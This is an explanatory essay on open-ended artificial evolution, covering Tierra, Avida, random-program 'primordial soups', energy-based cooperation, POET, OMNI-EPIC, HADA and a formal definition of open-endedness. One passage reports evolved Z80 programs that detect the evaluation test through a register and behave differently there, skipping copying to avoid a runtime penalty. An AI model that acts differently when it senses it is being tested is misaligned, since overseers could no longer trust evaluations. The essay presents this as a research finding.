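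The obvious objection is that the researchers rigged the result by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, because complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer to the question they asked, which was how a complex feature can arise at all, but the objection matters more for open-ended evolution. In the populations rewarded only for EQU, programs copied themselves, mutated and competed just as they did in the others, but the complex function never appeared, so replication with inherited variation was not enough to produce it. People had to supply a graded series of rewards, and that series was finite. In the lineage that the researchers traced, every program from step 306 onwards performed all nine functions, which left no new function to reward.

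### Measuring novelty

Standish writes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity of organisms at first and then peter out. The usual explanation is that the programs quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. But "peter out" is an impression, and observers can overlook continuing change in a population, as happened with the evoloop, so researchers looked for ways to measure it.

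Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed the best-known ones, the activity statistics. They start from the idea that useless variants soon vanish, so anything that persists is probably doing something useful. Each component of the system, which might be a genotype or a species, has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If aᵢ(t) is the counter of component *i* at time *t*, and D(t) is the number of components present, then:

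- cumulative activity is the sum of aᵢ(t) over all the components present;
- mean cumulative activity is that sum divided by D(t);
- new activity is the number of components whose counters are just passing a chosen threshold, divided by D(t).

The threshold is meant to exclude components that have survived by luck. To set it, researchers run a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same pattern of births, deaths and mutations, in which chance alone decides which individuals reproduce and die. A counter higher than the shadow's counters normally reach is evidence of selection. In an open-ended system, new activity should continue indefinitely while diversity, mean cumulative activity or both keep growing.

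In 1997 Bedau, Packard and colleagues compared the fossil record with Evita, a system similar to Tierra. Diversity and cumulative activity among fossil families showed a long upward trend. Evita did not show the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that Tierra-like systems lack the open-ended behaviour of life on Earth.

The conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is indirect. Evita allowed little interaction between programs and had no parasites, which were Tierra's main source of new ways of life. The comparison also uses families for animals and plants but genotypes for programs, and nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth. In *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor (1999) applied the same statistics to Cosmos, his own Tierra-like system. He concluded that designers of such systems should pay more attention to what their organisms can do, and to the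 environments and interactions that open-ended evolution requires.

Standish measured complexity in Tierra itself. His measure counts how much of a program matters to its behaviour. Take a program of length ℓ, and let ω be the number of programs of the same length that behave identically. Tierra has 32 instructions, so the complexity, counted in instructions, is:

C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

Suppose that 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without affecting what the program does. Then ω is 32²⁰ and C is 60. Standish ran programs against one another in pairs and compared the outcomes to decide which ones behave identically. He could not compute ω exactly, so he estimated it by sampling mutants, which took nearly eight years of processor time.

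He analysed a run of 6 billion instructions in which length gave no built-in advantage. Programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but they did not become more complex. The ancestor scored about 70, and none of the other 25 types he distinguished scored higher. A 397-instruction program that appeared about halfway through the run scored only 34, so more than nine-tenths of its length made no difference to its behaviour.

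### Applying Taylor's requirements to Tierra

In his 2015 paper, Taylor lists five features that he considers necessary, and together sufficient, for open-ended evolution. Tierra has some of them in full and others only in part:

- **Individuals that reproduce robustly.** Tierra's ban on overwriting ensures this. Taylor calls the ban a critical design decision, but adds that it leaves the programs relatively isolated.
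- **A medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.** Ray notes that instruction sets like Tierra's can in principle express any computation. But Tierra's programs have nothing to sense or act on except memory and one another's code. Some of the most remarkable events in biological evolution produced new senses and new ways of acting on the world.
- **Individuals that can produce more complex offspring.** Tierra meets this requirement in von Neumann's way, because the processor both runs a program's instructions and copies them.
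- **Mutational pathways to other viable individuals.** Ray's language offers many, and in a few days his software collected over 29,000 genotypes that could copy themselves. But the runs that stuck at 27 or 30 instructions had no easy route to the better programs that existed.
- **A drive for continued evolution.** Hosts and parasites provided this by changing the conditions that the other had to survive in. Ray expected such contests to feed on themselves and keep adding complexity. They can also end, as when hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites.

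The claim that the five are sufficient remains untested, since no artificial system clearly has them all.

A system that stops producing one kind of novelty may go on producing another. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, builds on the work of Banzhaf and colleagues to distinguish three kinds, according to how much an observer's original description of the system has to change:

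- *Exploratory* novelty fits the existing description. In a simulation of virtual creatures, an example would be a leg of a new length.
- *Expansive* novelty requires a new description but no new concepts, such as legs in a world where creatures had only slithered.
- *Transformational* novelty requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where creatures had only moved along the ground.

Tierra could produce exploratory novelty for longer than anyone could watch. There are 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible programs of 80 instructions, and even if only a tiny fraction of them work, no run could produce all of those. Parasitism is harder to classify. If the original description covers only programs that copy themselves with their own code, a program that uses its neighbour's code is at least an expansive novelty and arguably a transformational one. Tierra's plateau means that it produced several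 novelties of this kind early on and then no more.

Taylor's explanation for such plateaus bears on whether replication leads to open-ended evolution. He finds that the standard Darwinian processes, in which organisms develop, face selection and reproduce with variation, account only for exploratory novelty. The other two kinds of novelty depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world. Physical parts have many properties, so a part that evolved for one purpose can be useful for another. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any fly. Most simulated worlds offer few such opportunities, but Tierra had at least one. Programs could use their neighbours' copying routines, which is how parasitism arose.

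### Small worlds, short runs and the choice of measure

Someone who still expects replication to lead to endless novelty can reply that Tierra was too small, that nobody ran it for long enough, or that the measurements missed the novelty it produced.

Some evidence suggests that the runs were too short. Standish concedes that his run was not especially long and that complexity might take much longer to accumulate in the unused parts of a program. The program with the unrolled loop came from a run two and a half times as long.

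Whether that program is more complex than its ancestor depends on the measure. Ray presents it as an example of evolution increasing complexity, because its method of copying is more intricate than the ancestor's. But it has only 36 instructions, so its score on Standish's measure could be at most 36, which is about half the ancestor's. Activity statistics, by contrast, can overstate what a system has achieved. Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a world of agents with evolving neural networks, passed the test for unbounded evolution. Taylor cites that work but still judges that no artificial system has produced evolution interesting enough to make its researcher unwilling to switch it off.

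Experiments with living bacteria provide stronger evidence about both time and the size of the world. In 1988 Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), which keeps twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks. He explains in the LTEE's *Evolution of Novelty* that he made the environment as simple as possible, which should have limited the opportunity for new functions, but that the bacteria still evolved new ways of living. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the start. This took more than 30,000 generations, about twice the roughly 16,000 generations of the 2003 Avida runs.

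Novelty can therefore evolve in a plain environment, even after a long time without any. But the bacteria started with a great deal, including a working metabolism and all the possibilities of real chemistry. This fits Taylor's view that the important difference is in the materials and laws evolution has to work with.

Ray extended Tierra to a network of computers, hoping that programs would exploit the natural complexity of the internet and that an explosion of new forms would follow. According to Standish, Ray's team kept programs made of several cells from reverting to single cells, but did not get complexity to grow.

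Of the three replies, only the one about time allows that replication with inherited variation could be enough for open-ended evolution. It would not be enough if a richer world were also needed. Tierra and Avida show that it is enough for programs to evolve and get better at whatever earns them more descendants. Because a person wrote the first replicator in both systems, they don't show whether one could arise without a designer. Later experiments with random programs have tested this.

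## Random programs that start to copy themselves

Self-copying programs can arise without a designer. John Koza found some by randomly searching Lisp programs, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). In 1996 A. N. Pargellis measured how often they appeared among random machine instructions, where they arose by chance, either in the starting code or through mutation. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether random programs that can rewrite one another would also produce replicators.

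### The primordial soup

The "primordial soup" holds 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, extends the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a running program can overwrite itself.

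In each round, or epoch, the simulator does three things:

1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte until the program ends or reaches a limit.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Nothing scores the programs. Their number never changes, so a program can multiply only by overwriting the program it is paired with. If S is a replicator and F is any other program, S + F becomes S + S.

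One replicator that arose in the soup copies itself with the loop `[{.>]`. Each pass moves the writing pointer one place left, copies a byte, and moves the reading pointer one place right. This fills the partner from its far end, so the copy is reversed. The program is a palindrome, so the reversed copy works just as well. The program has no separate description of itself of the kind von Neumann used.

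To detect a takeover, the researchers used a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = (Shannon entropy per byte) − (compressed size per byte)

Shannon entropy measures how varied the individual bytes are, while a compression program also takes advantage of repeated sequences. Random bytes are varied but don't compress, so the difference between their entropy and compressed size is close to zero. A soup full of copies of one program compresses very well, so the difference is large. The researchers also tagged every byte with its time and place of origin. When a program takes over, the number of different tags falls sharply, because most bytes in the soup now descend from a few originals.

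In one run traced this way, the first replicator arose around epoch 2,355. It could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators later took over.

The researchers made 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Random mutation | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | About 16,000 | Yes | About 40% |
| Random programs | About 16,000 | No | About 50% |
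| Random programs | 128 | Yes | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | 128 | Yes | 22% |

The short runs suggest that replicators were not usually present from the start. If they had been, they would have taken over more of these runs, since a single hand-written replicator took over about a fifth of soups in the same time. Replicators also arose in runs without mutation, so random errors are not needed. The team concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

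### Appearing and taking over

High-order entropy reveals a replicator only after it has spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 study, tests individual programs instead. Its detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs whatever the program wrote over them next to fresh random bytes, and so on for five generations. It repeats this nine times and looks for bytes that survive reliably. A program counts as a replicator if it scores at least 48 out of 64.

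The detector made it possible to compare the soup with simply drawing programs at random:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random draws, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random draws, with bytes in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random draws, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
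| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Gradual random mutation also did better than the soup when the new bytes came from the last of these distributions.

Interaction is therefore a less powerful way of finding replicators than the 2024 study suggested. It still does about six times better than blind chance, and the best byte distributions came from people who knew which bytes were useful. But random draws with a similar mix of bytes to the soup's find replicators faster than the soup does, so much of the benefit of interaction may come from making useful bytes more common.

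Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators assemble gradually from smaller copied pieces. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Even strict limits only made replicators appear somewhat later, though the limits stopped them from taking over. So a replicator in BFF can appear by luck, without any earlier selection. It then needs interactions to spread.

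The odds that a replicator will appear depend heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program. Replicators that copied whole programs soon developed from it, and they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 bytes. No replicator appeared in SUBLEQ or its variant in billions of executions, although a hand-written one often took over the soup. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal but is not the only factor.

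### Adding problems to solve

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) gives random programs something to do besides copying themselves. The programs use the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. There are 524,288 of them, each 32 bytes long, and they are divided among 32 niches, which are separate grids of 128 by 128 cells. Each niche has its own polynomial for the programs to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

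Before a program interacts with a partner, the simulator tests it on three inputs between 0 and 15. A program that gives three correct answers interacts with probability up to 1, and one that fails interacts with probability 0.3. In 95% of pairings the partner is a neighbour in the same niche, and in the other 5% it can come from anywhere. The simulator then joins the two programs, runs them and splits them, as in the earlier soup.

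A program is not copied for passing the test, and one that solves its task but cannot copy itself will eventually lose its place to one that can. A solution therefore spreads only inside a self-copying program. Unlike Avida, which also rewarded calculation, this system started without a replicator. Copying and calculation both emerged from random bytes over a million epochs, and the programs that came to dominate a niche usually did both.

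### From bulky to compact copiers

The first successful replicators, which Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push, consist of one short pattern repeated from end to end. Each repeat loads two bytes and pushes them into the partner program's memory. The program has no loop, so the copying code takes up all 32 bytes.

Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A program needs only a few bytes to set where LDIR starts reading and where it writes the copy. The rest of the program can hold other code, which LDIR also copies.

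This explains why the number of tasks solved first fell and then rose. Load–Push programs had no room for calculation, and as they spread they overwrote programs that could solve tasks. The LDIR programs that later replaced them had room for calculation, so solutions could accumulate.

LDIR programs also won without tasks, though more slowly. Every selected pair interacted in that control, which gave it an advantage and makes the faster turnover with tasks more convincing. The 2024 team had seen a similar succession among 16-byte Z80 programs, also without tasks.

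LDIR probably wins anyway because it tolerates mutation better. Cicala and colleagues put each type of replicator through one, four or eight rounds of mutation and copying, with 100 trials of each. LDIR programs kept working most often. The LDIR program they tested needed only four of its bytes to copy itself, so most mutations hit code that copying did not depend on.

The researchers then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. The remaining instruction, LDD, copies one byte at a time, so a program has to build its own loop around it. The hand-made example from the mutation tests takes 11 bytes. LDD replicators took over consistently when programs had calculation tasks to solve. Without tasks, the change to LDD copying was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

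### Charging for running time

Cicala and colleagues also made calculation costly. A program that passes the test after *k* steps interacts with probability:

p = 1 − C × k / 512

C is the size of the penalty, and 512 is the maximum number of steps. With the usual value of C = 0.3, the probability is about 0.97 for a program that stops after 50 steps and 0.7 for one that runs to the limit. Raising C did not change how often solutions evolved, but it made them shorter. Programs acquired an instruction that halts them as soon as they reach the answer.

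In a minority of runs, some programs began to behave differently during the test than during interactions. The simulator supplies the test input in a storage location called register D, which always holds zero during an interaction. These programs halted only when D was not zero.

Some programs went further and skipped copying during the test, where it wasted steps. In one that calculates n², the processor reads the two bytes of the LDIR instruction as part of another instruction's address if D is not zero, so nothing is copied. When D is zero, the program jumps to a slightly different starting point, from which the same bytes mean "copy". The penalty on steps applied only to calculation, but it also changed the code for reproduction because both share the same 32 bytes.

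### One hard task or many connected ones

Populations that worked on a single task did badly. Each of the 32 tasks had its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a niche had, but these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Rewarding answers for being close to correct made no significant difference.

The same number of programs did far better when divided among connected niches. Programs that solved an easy task occasionally entered another niche, where their descendants could adapt the code. This worked much better when 5% of pairings were made across the whole population than when none or half were. With none, the niches solved only linear tasks such as 2n, and with half, the harder solutions evolved less often.

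The team traced which niches had supplied programs to which others, and used a common route as a training sequence for whole populations, running from 2n through n² + n and 2n² + n to the cubic tasks. This sequence worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than the more obvious one that began n, n², n³. One evolved program calculates n² + n in 8 bytes by adding n to itself in a loop. A similar program for n² needs a ninth byte to subtract n at the end, even though n² looks like the easier polynomial.

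The most important control for the relation between replication and improvement replaced self-copying with an outer loop. When two programs met, the simulator simply overwrote one with an exact copy of the other. This version solved more of the hard tasks:

| Tasks | Runs that solved a given task, with self-copying | Runs that solved a given task, with copying by the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
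| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

When the simulator did the copying, the copies were exact and all 32 bytes were free for calculation. Improvement in this system therefore needs something to copy the successful programs, but they don't have to copy themselves. Self-copying populations reached the same solutions by more varied routes, even when the researchers adjusted mutation rates in both versions. Cicala and colleagues say this variety did not help the programs solve more tasks.

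### Programs on an energy budget

In the Z80 study, running time affected only a program's chance of interacting. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made every action, including copying, draw on a limited store of energy. Their 16,384 random Z80 programs receive 24 units of energy per epoch and spend one unit on each operation. Two paired programs run at the same time in shared memory, and the one with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction.

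The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but wastes 20% of it. Suppose that copying costs 11 units and that a thief takes 16. Their payoff formula then gives these changes in a program's energy:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more by stealing energy, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other gain less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and shared interests. Jha and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean only that a program does not steal. A cooperating program still reproduces by overwriting its partner.

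Self-copying programs evolved, and stealing remained uncommon even when the simulator paired programs at random, so repeated encounters between relatives can't explain the result. Jha and colleagues suggest that theft drains the energy both programs need, so a thief may run out before it finishes copying. In one recorded encounter, a cooperator overwrote the thief's STEAL instruction while the thief was still running.

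The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a test without mutation, thieves did worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the explanation predicts. But in a broader set of runs, thieves made up 11% of the population when a theft took 4 units, 31% at 16, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64. The share of stolen energy that was wasted made little difference. In a variant that also allowed sharing and always let the richer program run first, stealing became widespread under some settings.

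Jha and colleagues used a simpler model, in which agents always cooperate or always steal and the richer agent of each pair is more likely to replace the other. In this model, the timing of reproduction determines which behaviour spreads. Thieves take over if the pair interacts first and the energy gained decides who reproduces, while cooperators take over if energy from earlier encounters decides it. When timing could also evolve, cooperation won in the settings where mutual theft reduced the pair's total energy or left it unchanged. The Z80 tasks showed the reverse influence, with useful behaviour changing how programs reproduce.

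Programs also solved more problems when the simulator supplied less free energy. In these further runs, they could gain energy by adding a fixed number to their own input or by adding their input to their partner's. The second calculation gave energy to both partners and became dominant, though a program could gain more by doing the first while its partner did the second.

When some places received much more energy than others, populations whose members were paired at random remained simple and poor in energy, but those whose members met only their neighbours evolved more complex replicators. These replicators began in the energy-rich areas and spread to poorer ones.

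### What people supplied, and whether novelty continued

People supplied the language for these soups, the processor that runs it, and the rule that joins and splits programs, but they wrote replicators only for the control runs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares BFF with the self-copying patterns that Nils Barricelli obtained from simple interacting elements, and notes that BFF depends on a fixed interpreter. The Z80 provided even more help because its engineers had already built an instruction that copies a block of memory, so programs only had to evolve a way to use it.

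Without tasks, programs got better at copying themselves, as when LDIR programs replaced Load–Push programs. They got better at calculation only after people chose the tasks and rewarded the answers. People also chose the niches, although no one planned the routes that solutions took between them.

It is much less clear whether new forms would keep appearing. The 2024 team described its evidence for growing complexity after the first replicators as anecdotal, and in some soups later replicators stayed broadly similar to earlier ones. High-order entropy can't show whether new forms keep appearing. It measures structure in the soup at one moment, so a soup full of one unchanging replicator can score highly.

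In a version of the Z80 experiment with 64 niches and more difficult polynomials, a 32-byte program evolved that calculates n⁶ + n² + n. The researchers changed a single byte to turn it into a program for a polynomial of degree 14. This suggests that such short programs can do more than the original 32 tasks required. But people chose the new targets, as they chose the rewarded functions in Avida.

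The programs' use of register D to detect whether they were being tested is a better candidate for novelty that no one had specified. The register was intended to carry an input. Taylor argues that the more radical kinds of novelty depend on parts with several possible uses, and this is a small example. It arose in a minority of runs, in programs that could not grow beyond a fixed limit of 32 bytes.

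## POET and other open-ended systems in which nothing copies itself

In the Z80 soups, people chose the problems and the programs found solutions. Some machine-learning systems generate the problems as well. An early example is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which creates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. The walkers can't copy themselves, and an outer loop selects which courses and walkers to keep. POET had a successor in 2020, and later systems use language models to invent a much wider range of tasks. All of these systems are relevant to whether novelty can continue without self-replication.

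### How POET works

A POET walker is a two-legged figure in a two-dimensional world. Its neural network takes in 24 measurements, such as the positions of its joints and the distance to obstacles ahead, and controls four motors in its hips and knees. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one walker whose network has random weights. It then does three things over and over, training in every round and doing the other two at intervals:

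1. It creates new courses. Any course whose walker scores at least 200 can be a parent. POET copies the parent's numbers, changes some of them slightly, and tries the new course on a copy of the parent's walker. A score below 50 suggests that the course is too hard to learn from, and a score above 300 that it is too easy, so POET rejects both. The most novel of the remaining courses join the population, and the oldest ones leave when it is full.
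2. It trains each walker on its own course. The training method tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor outscores the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

In one run, practice on a course with stumps led to better walking on flat ground. The walker on the flat course had first learned to move in a crouch. At round 400, POET created a similar course with small stumps, and the walker there inherited the crouch and kept stumbling. Over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET copied this walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the original croucher on flat ground for 3,000 rounds without transfers.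 It never stood up, and it scored only 309.

### Comparison with direct training

To test whether walkers needed POET to learn such skills, the researchers trained new walkers from scratch on difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method and made five attempts at each course.

| Course | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
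| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

These walkers typically moved forward and then froze in front of a hard obstacle. Standing still avoided the penalty for falling, so training never got them past the obstacle.

In a second comparison, new walkers trained on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. They could often learn the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones. The hardest targets combined stumps, gaps and roughness at 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the maximum values in a standard version of the walking task.

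Both comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course that it had already solved. Nobody can be sure that POET will solve a course chosen in advance. The training budget in the second comparison also covered only the target's line of descent, although POET had to maintain many other courses to have walkers available for transfer. A third test avoids much of this difficulty by comparing POET with a version without transfers, which solved none of the hardest class of courses.

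### Enhanced POET

The original POET could only vary the obstacles on its list. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that sets the height of the ground at each point. Mutations can add parts to this network, so the terrain can become more and more intricate.

Without a list of obstacles, POET needed another way to tell whether a course was novel. The new method compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. It tests every current and archived walker on each course, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and converts the ranks into numbers from −0.5 to 0.5.

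Suppose that walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it to clear stumps. On flat ground the order is A, B, C, and on a course with high stumps it is C, B, A. Listing the values for A, B and C in turn, the two courses get:

- flat ground: (0.5, 0, −0.5)
- high stumps: (−0.5, 0, 0.5)

The distance between them is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A third course on which the walkers ranked A, B, C would be at distance 0 from flat ground, however different it looked. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest courses.

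The researchers also set a stricter test for transfers, which cut the training needed by about a fifth. Lastly, they added a measure of continuing novelty called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It counts a new course only if the course is neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far in the run and a walker eventually solves it.

The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. The richer terrain probably accounts for most of this difference. When Wang and colleagues tested the new novelty measure and the new transfer rule separately on the original obstacles, POET only matched its earlier variety and difficulty.

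### Language models that invent tasks

However intricate its terrain, Enhanced POET could only set walking tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, used language models to invent tasks of many kinds for a simulated wheeled robot. Each cycle has five steps:

1. A language model reads several related tasks from an archive, including some that the robot failed to learn, and describes a new one in English.
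2. A language model writes the code for the task, which defines the simulated world, the reward and the test for success.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from a copy of the controller that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the system modifies the task and tries again, and after several failures it archives the task as failed.

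The third step replaces a formula for novelty with a judgement learned from human writing. A system that accepted every learnable task could go on forever training the robot to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and then a bridge that had both. It learned 16 tasks in that run and failed 6. A longer run of 200 cycles began with three tasks that involved no moving objects and later produced tasks with moving platforms, buttons, levers and balls to kick at moving targets. But no robot trained in the longer run. The researchers assumed that it would have learned every task, so the run shows how widely the language model could vary the tasks but not whether a robot could learn them.

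Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, point out that the agents in systems like OMNI-EPIC do not rewrite the mechanism that improves them. Their system, HADA, designs optimisation algorithms, which are programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. One language-model agent edits the algorithm's code, and a second edits both the first agent's instructions and its own.

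In HADA, a fixed outer loop chooses an earlier version of the algorithm, has the agents edit it, runs the tests and stores the result. The loop favours versions with high scores and few descendants, a method borrowed from self-modifying coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. After 100 cycles, HADA had turned a basic template into algorithms that outscored human-designed ones on three classes of problem.

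But HADA doesn't invent its own problems. An algorithm's score is the fraction of the possible improvement it achieves, so a score of 1 means it has found the best solution. On a fixed set of problems, progress has to end at that score, however thoroughly the agents rewrite their instructions.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in a way that applies to all these systems. An observer sees a system's outputs one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is:

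- novel if, for any t and any later output T, there is a still later output T′ that is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)];
- learnable if seeing more outputs always makes a later one easier to predict: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a television. Random static is learnable, because the observer eventually learns how often each value appears, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching to random, unrelated channels, each may be a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

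A fair coin gives a version with numbers. The observer doesn't know that the coin is fair, and the error is the square of the difference between prediction and result:

| Process | Prediction after t outputs | Average error for output T | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 for heads and 0 for tails | Share of heads so far | 0.25 + 0.25/t | No | Yes |
| Output +T for heads and −T for tails | 0 | T² | Yes | No |
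| Add 1 to a running total for heads, subtract 1 for tails | The present total | T − t | Yes | Yes |

In the first process, the average error falls from 0.5 after one flip to 0.2525 after a hundred, but the thousandth flip is no harder to predict than the next one. In the second, later outputs are further from 0 and so harder to predict, and studying earlier ones doesn't help.

The third process, a running total of coin flips, meets both conditions, but few people would call it open-ended. Hughes and colleagues can reply that the observer's choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting, and that no sensible observer cares about this total. But then whether a system counts as open-ended depends largely on the observer.

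The same problem affects their account of POET. They call its courses novel because mutations are unpredictable, and learnable because each mutation is small. Courses that drifted at random, with no walkers to solve them, would count as novel and learnable for the same reasons. The definition is more informative if the observer tries to predict what the walkers will be able to do.

Making the observer explicit also lets researchers test whether a system is open-ended, once they fix the observer and a time limit. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with an imagined system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn from them, an alien that already knows more may find them learnable but not novel, and a human engineer could find them both novel and learnable. By this definition, AlphaGo, which improved at Go by playing against itself, was open-ended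 for human players because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. A system can therefore be open-ended without replication or a population.

### Open-ended evolution or open-ended search?

Open-ended evolution is a narrower idea. POET might instead be an open-ended search, in which a fixed procedure keeps finding new things.

Taylor gives a reason for calling it search. Every evolving system has to produce organisms from their descriptions, evaluate them, and reproduce them with variation. He calls these processes intrinsic if the system's own components carry them out, and extrinsic if a separate, hard-coded mechanism does. Intrinsic processes can evolve, while extrinsic ones can change only in ways the designer has provided for. Taylor notes that even algorithms that select for novelty instead of a goal have an extrinsic standard, because the designer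 decides how to calculate novelty.

Tierra's programs could evolve into parasites because they did the copying themselves. A POET walker has no part in copying, so it can't become a parasite. It also can't change the test for new courses.

POET's courses do, however, meet the usual conditions for Darwinian evolution. They vary, they inherit their parents' parameters, and some leave more descendants than others. Walkers also spread by being copied, and about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a resident walker succeeded. A copy keeps what the original walker learned, and Taylor's scheme allows this inheritance of acquired skills.

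The population also affects its own selection. A course survives only if it suits a current walker, and in Enhanced POET its novelty depends on how all the walkers perform on it. This gives POET some of the pressure to keep evolving that hosts and parasites provided in Tierra. Taylor observes that some of the three processes are extrinsic in every existing artificial system, so requiring fully intrinsic evolution would exclude Tierra too.

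POET's courses do evolve, but "open-ended evolution" is too strong a term for the system, because the walkers always have the same body and network size, and the courses are always stretches of ground. "Open-ended search that uses evolution" is a better description. OMNI-EPIC is less Darwinian because it picks tasks from its archive at random, whether or not the robot solved them, so being solved does not directly give a task more descendants. In HADA, part of the variation process is intrinsic, since an agent edits its own instructions. Even the testing procedure is open to editing, but the outer loop still chooses which version the agents work on next.

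### Evidence of stalling

The original POET is the clearest case of stalling. Hughes and colleagues report another in AdA, an agent that Bauer and colleagues trained in 2023 on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a three-dimensional world. AdA's gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

OMNI-EPIC has not visibly stalled. Faldor and colleagues used a version of ANNECS that counts a task only if a language model also judges it interesting, and the count kept rising "for as long as we could afford to run it". This is weak evidence, because the runs with training were short and the original POET also made steady progress at first. The judge and the task generator are both language models, so they may share blind spots. Faldor and colleagues found no matches for the tasks online, but they can't rule out that some resemble tasks in the model's training data.

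Wang and colleagues call their algorithm "arguably unbounded" but expect even Enhanced POET to stall eventually, because its domain offers only so many kinds of ground that a walker can cross. This resembles Taylor's explanation for the plateau in Tierra. OMNI-EPIC's tasks have to run in one physics simulator, and Faldor and colleagues propose letting the system modify that simulator or write new ones.

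Besides a richer world, an open-ended system may need a more capable agent. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA could handle a wider range of tasks when they trained it on more tasks, and also when they made its neural network larger. OMNI-EPIC's robot has only six actions, including doing nothing, so a language model could easily invent tasks that no robot with those actions could learn.

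## The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In most systems that improve themselves, the part that makes the improvements never changes. POET's walkers get better, for example, but its training method stays the same. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with no such fixed part. The Gödel machine can rewrite all its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that a rewrite is worth making.

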